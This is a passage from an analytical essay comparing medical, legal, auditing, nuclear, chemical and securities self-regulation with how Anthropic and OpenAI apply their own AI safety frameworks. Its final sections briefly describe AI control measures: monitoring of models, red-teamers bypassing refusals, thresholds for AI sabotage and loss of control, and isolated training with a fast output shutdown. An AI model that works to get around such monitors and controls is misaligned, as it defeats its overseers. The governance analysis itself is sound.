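Allensworth and Gallagher also tested severity directly. They read the 2016–2020 decisions of Tennessee's medical board and the 2019–2020 decisions of the tribunal that hears cases against British doctors. They sorted the allegations against each doctor into six overlapping categories: criminal conviction, personal misuse of drugs or alcohol, malpractice, fraud, improper prescribing and sexual misconduct.

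Tennessee had nine types of penalty and the UK four, so the researchers sorted them into two groups. A penalty was modest if the doctor could keep practising, as with a fine, reprimand or probation, and severe if the doctor had to stop, through suspension, loss of the licence, voluntary surrender or retirement.

| Cases | Severe penalties in Tennessee | Severe penalties in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| All (482) | 56% | 88% |
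| Sexual misconduct (50) | 67% | 95% |
| Fraud (150) | 63% | 89% |
| Personal misuse of drugs or alcohol (15) | 100% | 57% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. The coding of the last is odd, because all eight Tennessee orders made the doctor's practice conditional on a treatment programme, which sounds like a modest penalty under the scheme. Otherwise, the scheme probably understates the overall gap. It treats a quiet retirement in Tennessee as equal to a public striking-off in Britain, and Tennessee's revocations are usually temporary. Struck-off doctors in Britain must wait at least five years to apply for readmission, and only 2 of the 13 who applied in 2019 succeeded.

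A bigger problem with the comparison is that British officials deal with less serious cases through warnings and agreed restrictions before any hearing, so the tribunal sees mostly grave ones. The Tennessee data include minor public discipline. Britain would therefore show a higher share of severe penalties even if both systems punished the same offences equally. Comparing cases within one category, such as sexual misconduct, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

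Tennessee also punished a larger share of its doctors. In 2018, about 1 in 535 received a serious penalty, compared with 1 in 1,300 in the UK. (The article's main text gives percentages ten times too low, but its footnote has the right figures.) Allensworth and Gallagher answer that American doctors probably misbehave more, since they can profit from selling prescriptions or unnecessary operations. Tennessee's board received about four times as many complaints per doctor as the UK regulator, and serious penalties amounted to 1.3% of complaints in Tennessee and 2.3% in the UK. This fits their explanation, but Americans may also be more willing to complain.

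In the federal database, 32% of Tennessee's penalties in 2019 and 2020 were severe, compared with 56% in Allensworth and Gallagher's hand-coded sample, which covers a longer period. Both figures are well below Britain's 88%, so the difference in severity is probably real. The cause is less certain, because British panels differ from Tennessee's in training, pay and written guidance as well as in how many doctors sit on them. Doctors formed the majority on about 29% of panels in a sample of British cases from 2019 and 2020. Comparing those panels' sanctions with those of the other British panels would test more directly whether doctors are more lenient with other doctors.

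### The path of a complaint

Suppose a woman believes that a doctor harmed her father by prescribing dangerous amounts of opioids. In a typical American state, as Allensworth and Gallagher describe the process, her case could fail or shrink at each of these points:

1. Reporting. She has to suspect that the prescriptions were wrong, know that the board exists and be willing to go through an investigation. Few others are likely to report the doctor. Colleagues often have a duty to do so but tend to stay loyal, and hospitals sometimes let a troublesome doctor leave quietly.
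2. Screening. A consultant from the same profession reads the complaint and advises whether it describes improper practice. If not, the board can close it.
3. Investigation. Staff collect records and interview witnesses, usually on a small budget. Licence fees pay for most boards, and the practitioners who run them also pay the fees.
4. The decision to charge. Another consultant, or a panel with a professional majority, decides whether the evidence justifies going further.
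5. A private letter. Instead of charging the doctor, the board can send a confidential warning, so future patients learn nothing.
6. Negotiation. If the board does bring charges, its lawyer and the doctor usually try to agree a penalty. They also negotiate the description of what happened, which can leave out the worst of it.
7. The hearing. If they can't agree, board members decide the facts and the penalty, generally under vague rules about protecting the public.
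8. Appeal and return. The doctor can ask a court to overturn a harsh decision, but the court can't make a lenient one harsher. A doctor who loses a licence can often apply to get it back.

An audit in Georgia found that about 2% of complaints led to public discipline, and that the board sent eight private letters for every public action. About 5% of complaints against American lawyers lead to a sanction of any kind. Many complaints deserve to fail, so these percentages alone do not show leniency. The private letters are stronger evidence of it, because in those cases the board found something wrong and kept it from the public.

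Allensworth and Gallagher contrast this with Britain, where they say regulators handle less than a third of serious complaints privately. Their footnote does not support the claim, because it shows that 632 of the 842 cases that passed initial screening in 2023, or 75%, ended privately.

Delay can also protect a doctor. Florida's board took an average of 434 days to resolve a case, according to a journalist's investigation. Tennessee's board took three years to act against a doctor whose prescribing had probably led to five overdose deaths in one year, and he kept an unrestricted licence in the meantime.

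Discipline can fail even at the final hearing, as a 2019 case in Tennessee shows. Michael Lapaglia, a doctor, was already on probation for a drug-dealing case when he began selling prescriptions for $300 in cash, some with another doctor's forged signature. He pleaded guilty to two federal crimes. Two of the three people on his panel were practising doctors. One of them, on his second day as a board member after a two-hour orientation, said he had seen "someone who has a good heart". Nobody told the panel that a federal appeals court had condemned a forced search that Lapaglia had performed on a suspect for the police. The panel gave him back his licence with fewer restrictions than before. Allensworth and Gallagher chose this case because it was bad, so it can't show how often boards behave this way. But it suggests that inexperience and missing information lead to leniency as readily as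 loyalty does.

### British doctors after Shipman

The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, also decided disciplinary cases against them until this century. In 1976 the general practitioner Harold Shipman pleaded guilty to forging prescriptions to supply his own drug addiction. The GMC sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. He went on to murder at least 215 patients, and the GMC struck him off only after a court had sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2000.

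A public inquiry into the failure, led by the judge Janet Smith, concluded that the GMC had put fairness to doctors ahead of the protection of patients wherever its procedures left room for discretion. Reforms since then have given lay people half the seats on the GMC's council and stopped doctors from electing its members. In 2008 the GMC lowered its standard of proof from the near-certainty that criminal courts require to a balance of probabilities. Since 2012 a separate tribunal service has heard the cases, usually with a lawyer, a lay member and a doctor on each panel. The panels follow published guidance on sanctions, and an outside authority can appeal if it thinks a penalty is too light.

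Each of these changes makes strict decisions easier, and the tribunal does make them. Between 2016 and 2020 it struck off doctors in 27.5% of its hearings, while Tennessee's board revoked licences in 4.8%. These figures can't show how much stricter the reforms made British discipline, because they compare Britain with Tennessee rather than with Britain before the reforms.

Regulators can also be too strict. After a court convicted the paediatrician Hadiza Bawa-Garba of manslaughter over a boy's death in an understaffed hospital, a medical tribunal suspended her for a year. The General Medical Council thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. Many doctors protested that she was being blamed for the hospital's failings and that colleagues would hide their mistakes as a result. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

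### Legal complaints in England and Wales

The Law Society both represented solicitors and dealt with complaints about them. Clients faced long delays, and in 2006 a government-appointed commissioner fined the Society for failing to produce an adequate plan to improve. In an earlier review for the government, David Clementi had recommended separating the two roles.

The Legal Services Act 2007 took complaints about poor service away from the profession. Since 2010 an independent Legal Ombudsman has handled them and can order lawyers to pay compensation. The Act also created the Legal Services Board, which has a lay majority and oversees the profession's regulators. The Law Society had meanwhile moved regulation into a separate arm, the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

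The Act changed redress for clients more than it changed discipline. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal still hears the most serious misconduct cases, and two of the three people on each panel are solicitors. It already punished dishonesty harshly before the Act. In *Bolton v Law Society* (1994), the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor who acts dishonestly should almost always be struck off, because clients must be able to trust any solicitor with their money. Concern for their shared reputation can therefore lead professionals to punish colleagues severely, at least for offences that every client understands.

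The newer regulator has also had serious failures. The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing, and a review for the Legal Services Board found that the Authority had not acted adequately beforehand. Separating the regulator from the profession removed one conflict of interest but did not ensure that the regulator would investigate in time.

### American auditors before and after Enron

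Audit firms check the accounts that companies give to investors. From the late 1970s, large American firms also checked each other, through a programme run by the accountants' professional body. Every three years one firm reviewed another's quality controls, and a board funded by the profession oversaw the reviews. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt amid an accounting scandal. A month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest review, conducted by Deloitte, one of its main rivals.

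Clients evidently learned something from the reviews. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after good reports and lost them after bad ones. But reviewers had little reason to be tough on a firm that might later review them, and the programme was meant more to correct weaknesses than to punish anyone.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced this system for auditors of public companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets standards, inspects the largest firms every year and others less often, and can fine or ban firms. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, supervises it.

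Inspection became much more demanding, but punishment was slow. The new board first fined one of the four largest firms in December 2007, when Deloitte paid $1 million. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits that inspectors had found at the four firms' American practices. It counted only 18 enforcement cases against the firms or their staff. Penalties later grew, and in 2024 KPMG's Dutch firm paid a record $25 million over cheating in training exams.

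The threat of inspection seems to have improved audits even when fines were rare. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This comparison is better evidence than a count of fines because it measures what auditors did.

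The board has also struggled to stay independent of the firms. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff learned which audits the board planned to inspect from contacts there, some of whom they reached through former board employees KPMG had hired. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the resulting case. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that experiments have linked to biased judgment.

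### North Carolina's dentists

A professional board can be lenient towards members and severe towards everyone else. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons began offering cheap teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. Most of the complaints that led to the letters came from dentists. They were mainly about the low prices and rarely mentioned harm to customers.

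The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, took action against North Carolina's dental board. The board argued that it was exempt from that law because it was a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The dissenting justices thought the board was exempt simply because North Carolina had made it a state agency.

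States could respond by supervising their boards more closely, giving outsiders control of them or accepting the legal risk. Several arranged for state officials to review board decisions. The ruling gave boards no direct reason to punish members more strictly, because competition law restrains boards that shut out rivals but doesn't require them to act on a colleague's mistakes. By Oshel and Steinbrook's count, serious actions by American medical boards fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023, though the pandemic and gaps in reporting may explain part of the fall.

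American medicine has been slow to reform itself in other ways. McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026) report that boards across the country have not taken up the 56 recommendations their team developed to protect patients from egregious wrongdoing. Nearly a decade after the dental ruling, Allensworth and Gallagher found that medical professionals still held a majority on every state medical board except Rhode Island's.

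## When companies have policed one another: nuclear power, chemicals and securities

Professional bodies mostly discipline individuals, but AI developers are companies, so industries that police their own companies may be a closer comparison. Three American cases are well documented. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants on behalf of the utilities that run them. Responsible Care is a safety and environmental programme run by the chemical industry's main trade association. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees firms that trade securities for the public. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* calls this arrangement "supervised self-regulation" and proposes copying it.

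| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | INPO, with advice from utilities | The trade association | FINRA, usually with federal approval |
| Who inspects? | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Each company assesses itself | FINRA staff |
| Who sees the results? | Utility chief executives and their insurer | The trade association | The public can see brokers' disciplinary records |
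| What is the penalty? | Peer pressure, higher premiums, pressure to shut down | Expulsion, which the association never used | Fines, suspensions, bans and expulsion |
| Who stands behind it? | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No public body enforces the codes | The Securities and Exchange Commission |

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of what followed, draws on interviews with more than a hundred people and also describes appalling safety practices before the accident. Its title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman, quoted in Barnett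 and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008): "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." An accident at the worst-run plant in the country could turn the public and the government against all the others.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, and its report describes INPO's inspections. A team of about 20 people reviews each site every two years. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection. The team spends two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks at the site and another week or two on the report. It also watches the operators work through exercises in a simulator. The utilities fund INPO, and it matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire staff who know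 as much as the people they inspect.

INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites with a 1. About 40% of sites got that grade and only 10–15% got a 3 or 4, so a poor performer stood out.

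The industry's mutual insurer also has access to the grades, and charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It expects its customers to belong to INPO, and would probably consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left. No utility had left by the time of the oil-spill commission's report.

INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives gave it more power after a review. The best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and sent sterner letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission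 (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The industry concluded that INPO had real power, but INPO had been pressing the company for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant.

The industry's record improved a great deal in INPO's first three decades. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave in 2010. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s, but by 2010 the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and utilities earn more from reactors that run without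 interruption. Researchers also cannot compare members with non-members, because every utility belongs to INPO.

INPO's work is harder to judge because it does not publish its grades, though it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. It presumably keeps the grades private because managers are more open about mistakes when the public will not hear of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes criticized INPO for inspecting plants too gently, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

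### Chemicals

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership.

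The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but did not say what results a company had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law restricts how far rival companies can punish each other.

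King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each one by the difference:

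relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They put the differences on a common scale, where a positive score means a facility is dirtier than similar ones. A firm's score is the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. The gap was statistically significant but small, given that firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it cannot establish that membership did harm. But it suggests that any benefit was probably small, because its margin of error runs from about 0.15 points slower to 0.01 points faster.

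Emissions from the industry as a whole, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after 1990. But the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and the average member's by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

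### Why a club without sanctions attracts poor performers

King and Lenox also found that companies with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to be members. This is adverse selection, which can occur when a group cannot keep out poor performers and outsiders cannot tell its members apart. A clean company gains little from membership because its record already shows that it performs well, while a dirty company can use membership to argue in court after an accident that it followed the industry's accepted practice. As more dirty companies join, membership becomes a worse sign of quality, and clean companies have less reason to join. Members can also cut their efforts after joining, a separate problem called moral hazard.

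The evidence of adverse selection is weaker than it first appears. The association enrolled its existing members in Responsible Care in 1990. Most of them had joined the association before the program existed, so they cannot have joined for its protection. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but the link between pollution and membership was only about half as strong. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving.

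### Later evidence on Responsible Care

Later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which try to correct for the kind of company that joins, suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. This supports King and Lenox's doubts. But membership also seems to have reduced accidents, by about 3 per 100 plants a year on one method and 0.7 on another, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The contrast with pollution makes sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may never notice.

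Responsible Care may also have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. The harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the programme existed. The industry seems to have got what it wanted, even though members were not reducing their emissions faster than other companies. King and Lenox had warned that this could happen. A trade association can protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them, whereas a fishing community has to protect the fish.

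The association did respond to criticism. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme that outsiders verified. From 2005 it required all members to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others, and found no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. One likely reason is that the auditors certified companies' management systems, and a company can have a good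 system on paper without setting itself demanding targets.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. It also reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions had fallen by 45% since 2017, while their hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% as more facilities reported them. Without figures for non-members, readers cannot tell from these numbers whether the programme made a difference.

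### Securities

FINRA has much stronger powers. Congress has let securities dealers regulate themselves under federal supervision since the 1930s, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong to it, so a firm can't avoid the rules by refusing to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, fines them and can expel them. It can also suspend individual brokers or ban them from the industry.

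The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises this work closely. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties, which it can reduce or cancel. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, without first giving the SEC a chance to review the decision. FINRA may therefore have to wait for the SEC in future before imposing expulsion, its harshest penalty.

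Despite these powers, the industry has kept many people with bad records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public BrokerCheck database to examine the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It found misconduct on the records of 7% of advisers, and of more than 15% at some of the largest firms. The median damages were $40,000, so most cases were not trivial. About a third of the advisers with misconduct had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues estimated in the March 2016 version that a past offender was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

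About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, so employers often acted. But other firms undid part of the punishment, since 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in financial services within a year. In their slides, Egan and colleagues describe the rate of repeat offending as "not consistent with swift and harsh punishment".

The study is a better test of the industry's discipline than of FINRA's, because employers decide whom to hire and a lifetime ban would be too harsh for many first offences. But FINRA held the records and could ban the worst repeat offenders. The study cannot show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside its authority.

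Publishing advisers' misconduct records has not solved the problem either. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* suggests that offenders find work again partly because unsophisticated investors do not know that the database exists. INPO shows its grades to very few people, but they include executives who can replace a plant's managers and an insurer that can raise the plant's premiums. Showing results to a few people who understand them and can act on them may do more to enforce standards than publishing them to a large audience that never looks at them.

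### What separates strong industry self-regulation from weak

Nuclear utilities had the strongest reason to police each other because one meltdown could threaten them all. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so they had little reason to fear helping a rival. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, but they could improve it without cutting pollution. A brokerage firm has even less at stake when a competitor employs a dishonest adviser, and may gain the competitor's unhappy customers.

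Inspection helps only if inspectors check what matters. INPO sends experienced engineers to watch a plant at work, whereas Responsible Care's auditors certify a management system. INPO also has no lobbying role. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was founded to protect companies from harmful regulation, and it still had that aim when it began policing them. For a similar reason, the oil-spill commission concluded that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, should not run a safety body for offshore drilling.

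Penalties need to vary in severity. INPO can question an executive in front of his peers, send more inspectors, complain to the company's board and press for a shutdown, while the insurer can raise premiums. The chemical association's only formal penalty was expulsion, which was too severe for a minor lapse and would have freed a serious polluter from the codes. The doctors in Freidson's group practice had the same problem.

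A credible threat from the state makes the smaller penalties work. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase that King and Lenox quote when they compare INPO with Responsible Care. A public agency's involvement is not enough if companies can refuse to cooperate. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

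These cases cannot show which feature matters most, because INPO had all of them. The closest thing to an experiment is Responsible Care after 2005, when the association added outside audits but penalties remained weak. Neither emissions nor accidents measurably improved. FINRA's record suggests that severe penalties and close state supervision are not enough either if firms can profit from hiring offenders. King's list in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* combines outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

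The federal oversight behind INPO is now shrinking. In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its oversight of reactors. Together with related changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which cites the industry's improved performance. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The NRC has told its staff to complete an assessment by December 2028 and then review its agreement with INPO. If INPO has been strict mainly because utilities feared the NRC, as the model by DeMarzo and colleagues would predict, its standards may slip as federal inspections decline, but they should hold if the utilities' fear of another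 accident matters more.

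## Who decides what when an AI developer applies its own framework

In its early years, Responsible Care let chemical companies assess themselves against codes that their trade association had written. AI developers assess themselves against frameworks they also write. The freedom this gives them depends on the wording of each framework and on who inside the company makes each decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe these decisions in enough detail to follow a model through them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds two weeks later. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance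 Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most decisions. The officer is a staff member who carries out the policy and decides how to interpret it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

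Suppose that each company has trained a model with unusual skill in biology and wants to release it.

### Choosing the dangers and setting the thresholds

Both companies' lists of dangers include biological weapons. OpenAI tracks AI's biological and chemical capabilities, its hacking ability, and its ability to speed up AI research. It sets thresholds for a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If OpenAI cannot yet measure a danger, it studies the danger further instead of setting a threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers less severe harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model to the list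 of dangers.

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research. None covers helping users to hack. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes and the chief executive decides. Both companies publish their changes, but outsiders have no vote.

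Under OpenAI's framework, the biology model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's most similar threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Neither company specifies numerically how much help is enough. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, each company could reasonably argue either that the model had reached its threshold or that it had not.

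The thresholds for automated AI research are more precise. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The company also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year's improvements in hardware and algorithms are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year's would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

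Even with these numbers, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. It has also decided that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold instead requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The two companies could therefore classify identical models differently without either breaking its own rules.

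### Testing the model and declaring the result

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to make it perform better. The advisory group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

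The advisory group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a score set in advance limits its discretion less than it appears to. If the biology model falls just short of the score, the group may conclude that the model is not High without ordering a deep dive. The group can also err on the side of caution, as OpenAI reports having done when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

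Outsiders cannot easily tell who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Anthropic says AI is changing too quickly for it to fix its tests in advance. Its experts choose the tests and draft a Risk Report, which must describe the evidence and state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold. Other staff comment on the draft before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Because Anthropic does not specify a required test result beforehand, outsiders can criticise its reasoning but cannot show that a model failed a test it had to pass.

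Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the biology model might come out between two of them. In that case, the policy requires a separate risk analysis only if Anthropic judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly.

Finding that a model has crossed a threshold has heavier consequences at OpenAI, where it can delay the release of a High model or halt development of a Critical one. At Anthropic, if the biology model crosses the lower threshold for weapons, the company has to maintain or improve protections it already uses. Anthropic therefore has less reason to avoid the finding, but the finding also restrains the company less. Crossing Anthropic's automated-research threshold matters more because it makes a model "highly capable" and can trigger an outside review or a delay.

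### Judging the safeguards

If OpenAI's advisory group finds that the biology model is High, staff compile a report on its safeguards. They might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch anyone who gets around the refusals, or that only trusted customers have access. Their evidence could include how long expert testers took to get past the safeguards. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without defining an acceptable level.

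OpenAI also instructs the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction is sensible for choosing between two equally effective safeguards, but if the evidence is unclear, it could nudge the group towards whatever delays the launch least.

The framework also has a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must publicly admit the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The public admission is the strongest of these limits, because OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other two.

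Anthropic distinguishes between the protections it plans to apply regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The two are nearly the same for the biology model, and Anthropic expects to meet both but does not guarantee it. The industry standard is much more demanding at higher thresholds, where a developer should, for instance, make a "strong argument" that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal the model or reliably bypass its safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

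Anthropic makes firmer promises in certain competitive situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
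- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises requires a delay when a close rival has weaker safeguards, which is probably when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

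Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good safety argument and thinks third parties should ultimately decide, but for now its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision.

### Signing off the release

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. They then send the Risk Report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and the trust, so any dissent usually reaches the board after the decision has been made.

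The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report in advance if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose the same danger anyway. The requirement is a useful check on a convenient argument, but the policy does not specify who decides whether it played a major role.

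Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive can accept or reject the advisory group's recommendation, or decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. By contrast, Michael Lapaglia had not appointed the Tennessee doctors who judged him, though they may have sympathised with him as a colleague. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, which gives it more formal power over an ordinary release than Anthropic's board has under Anthropic's policy.

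In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for the whole period from training to release. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

1. During research, the model works in an isolated environment without internet access. Monitors watch everything it does, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds.
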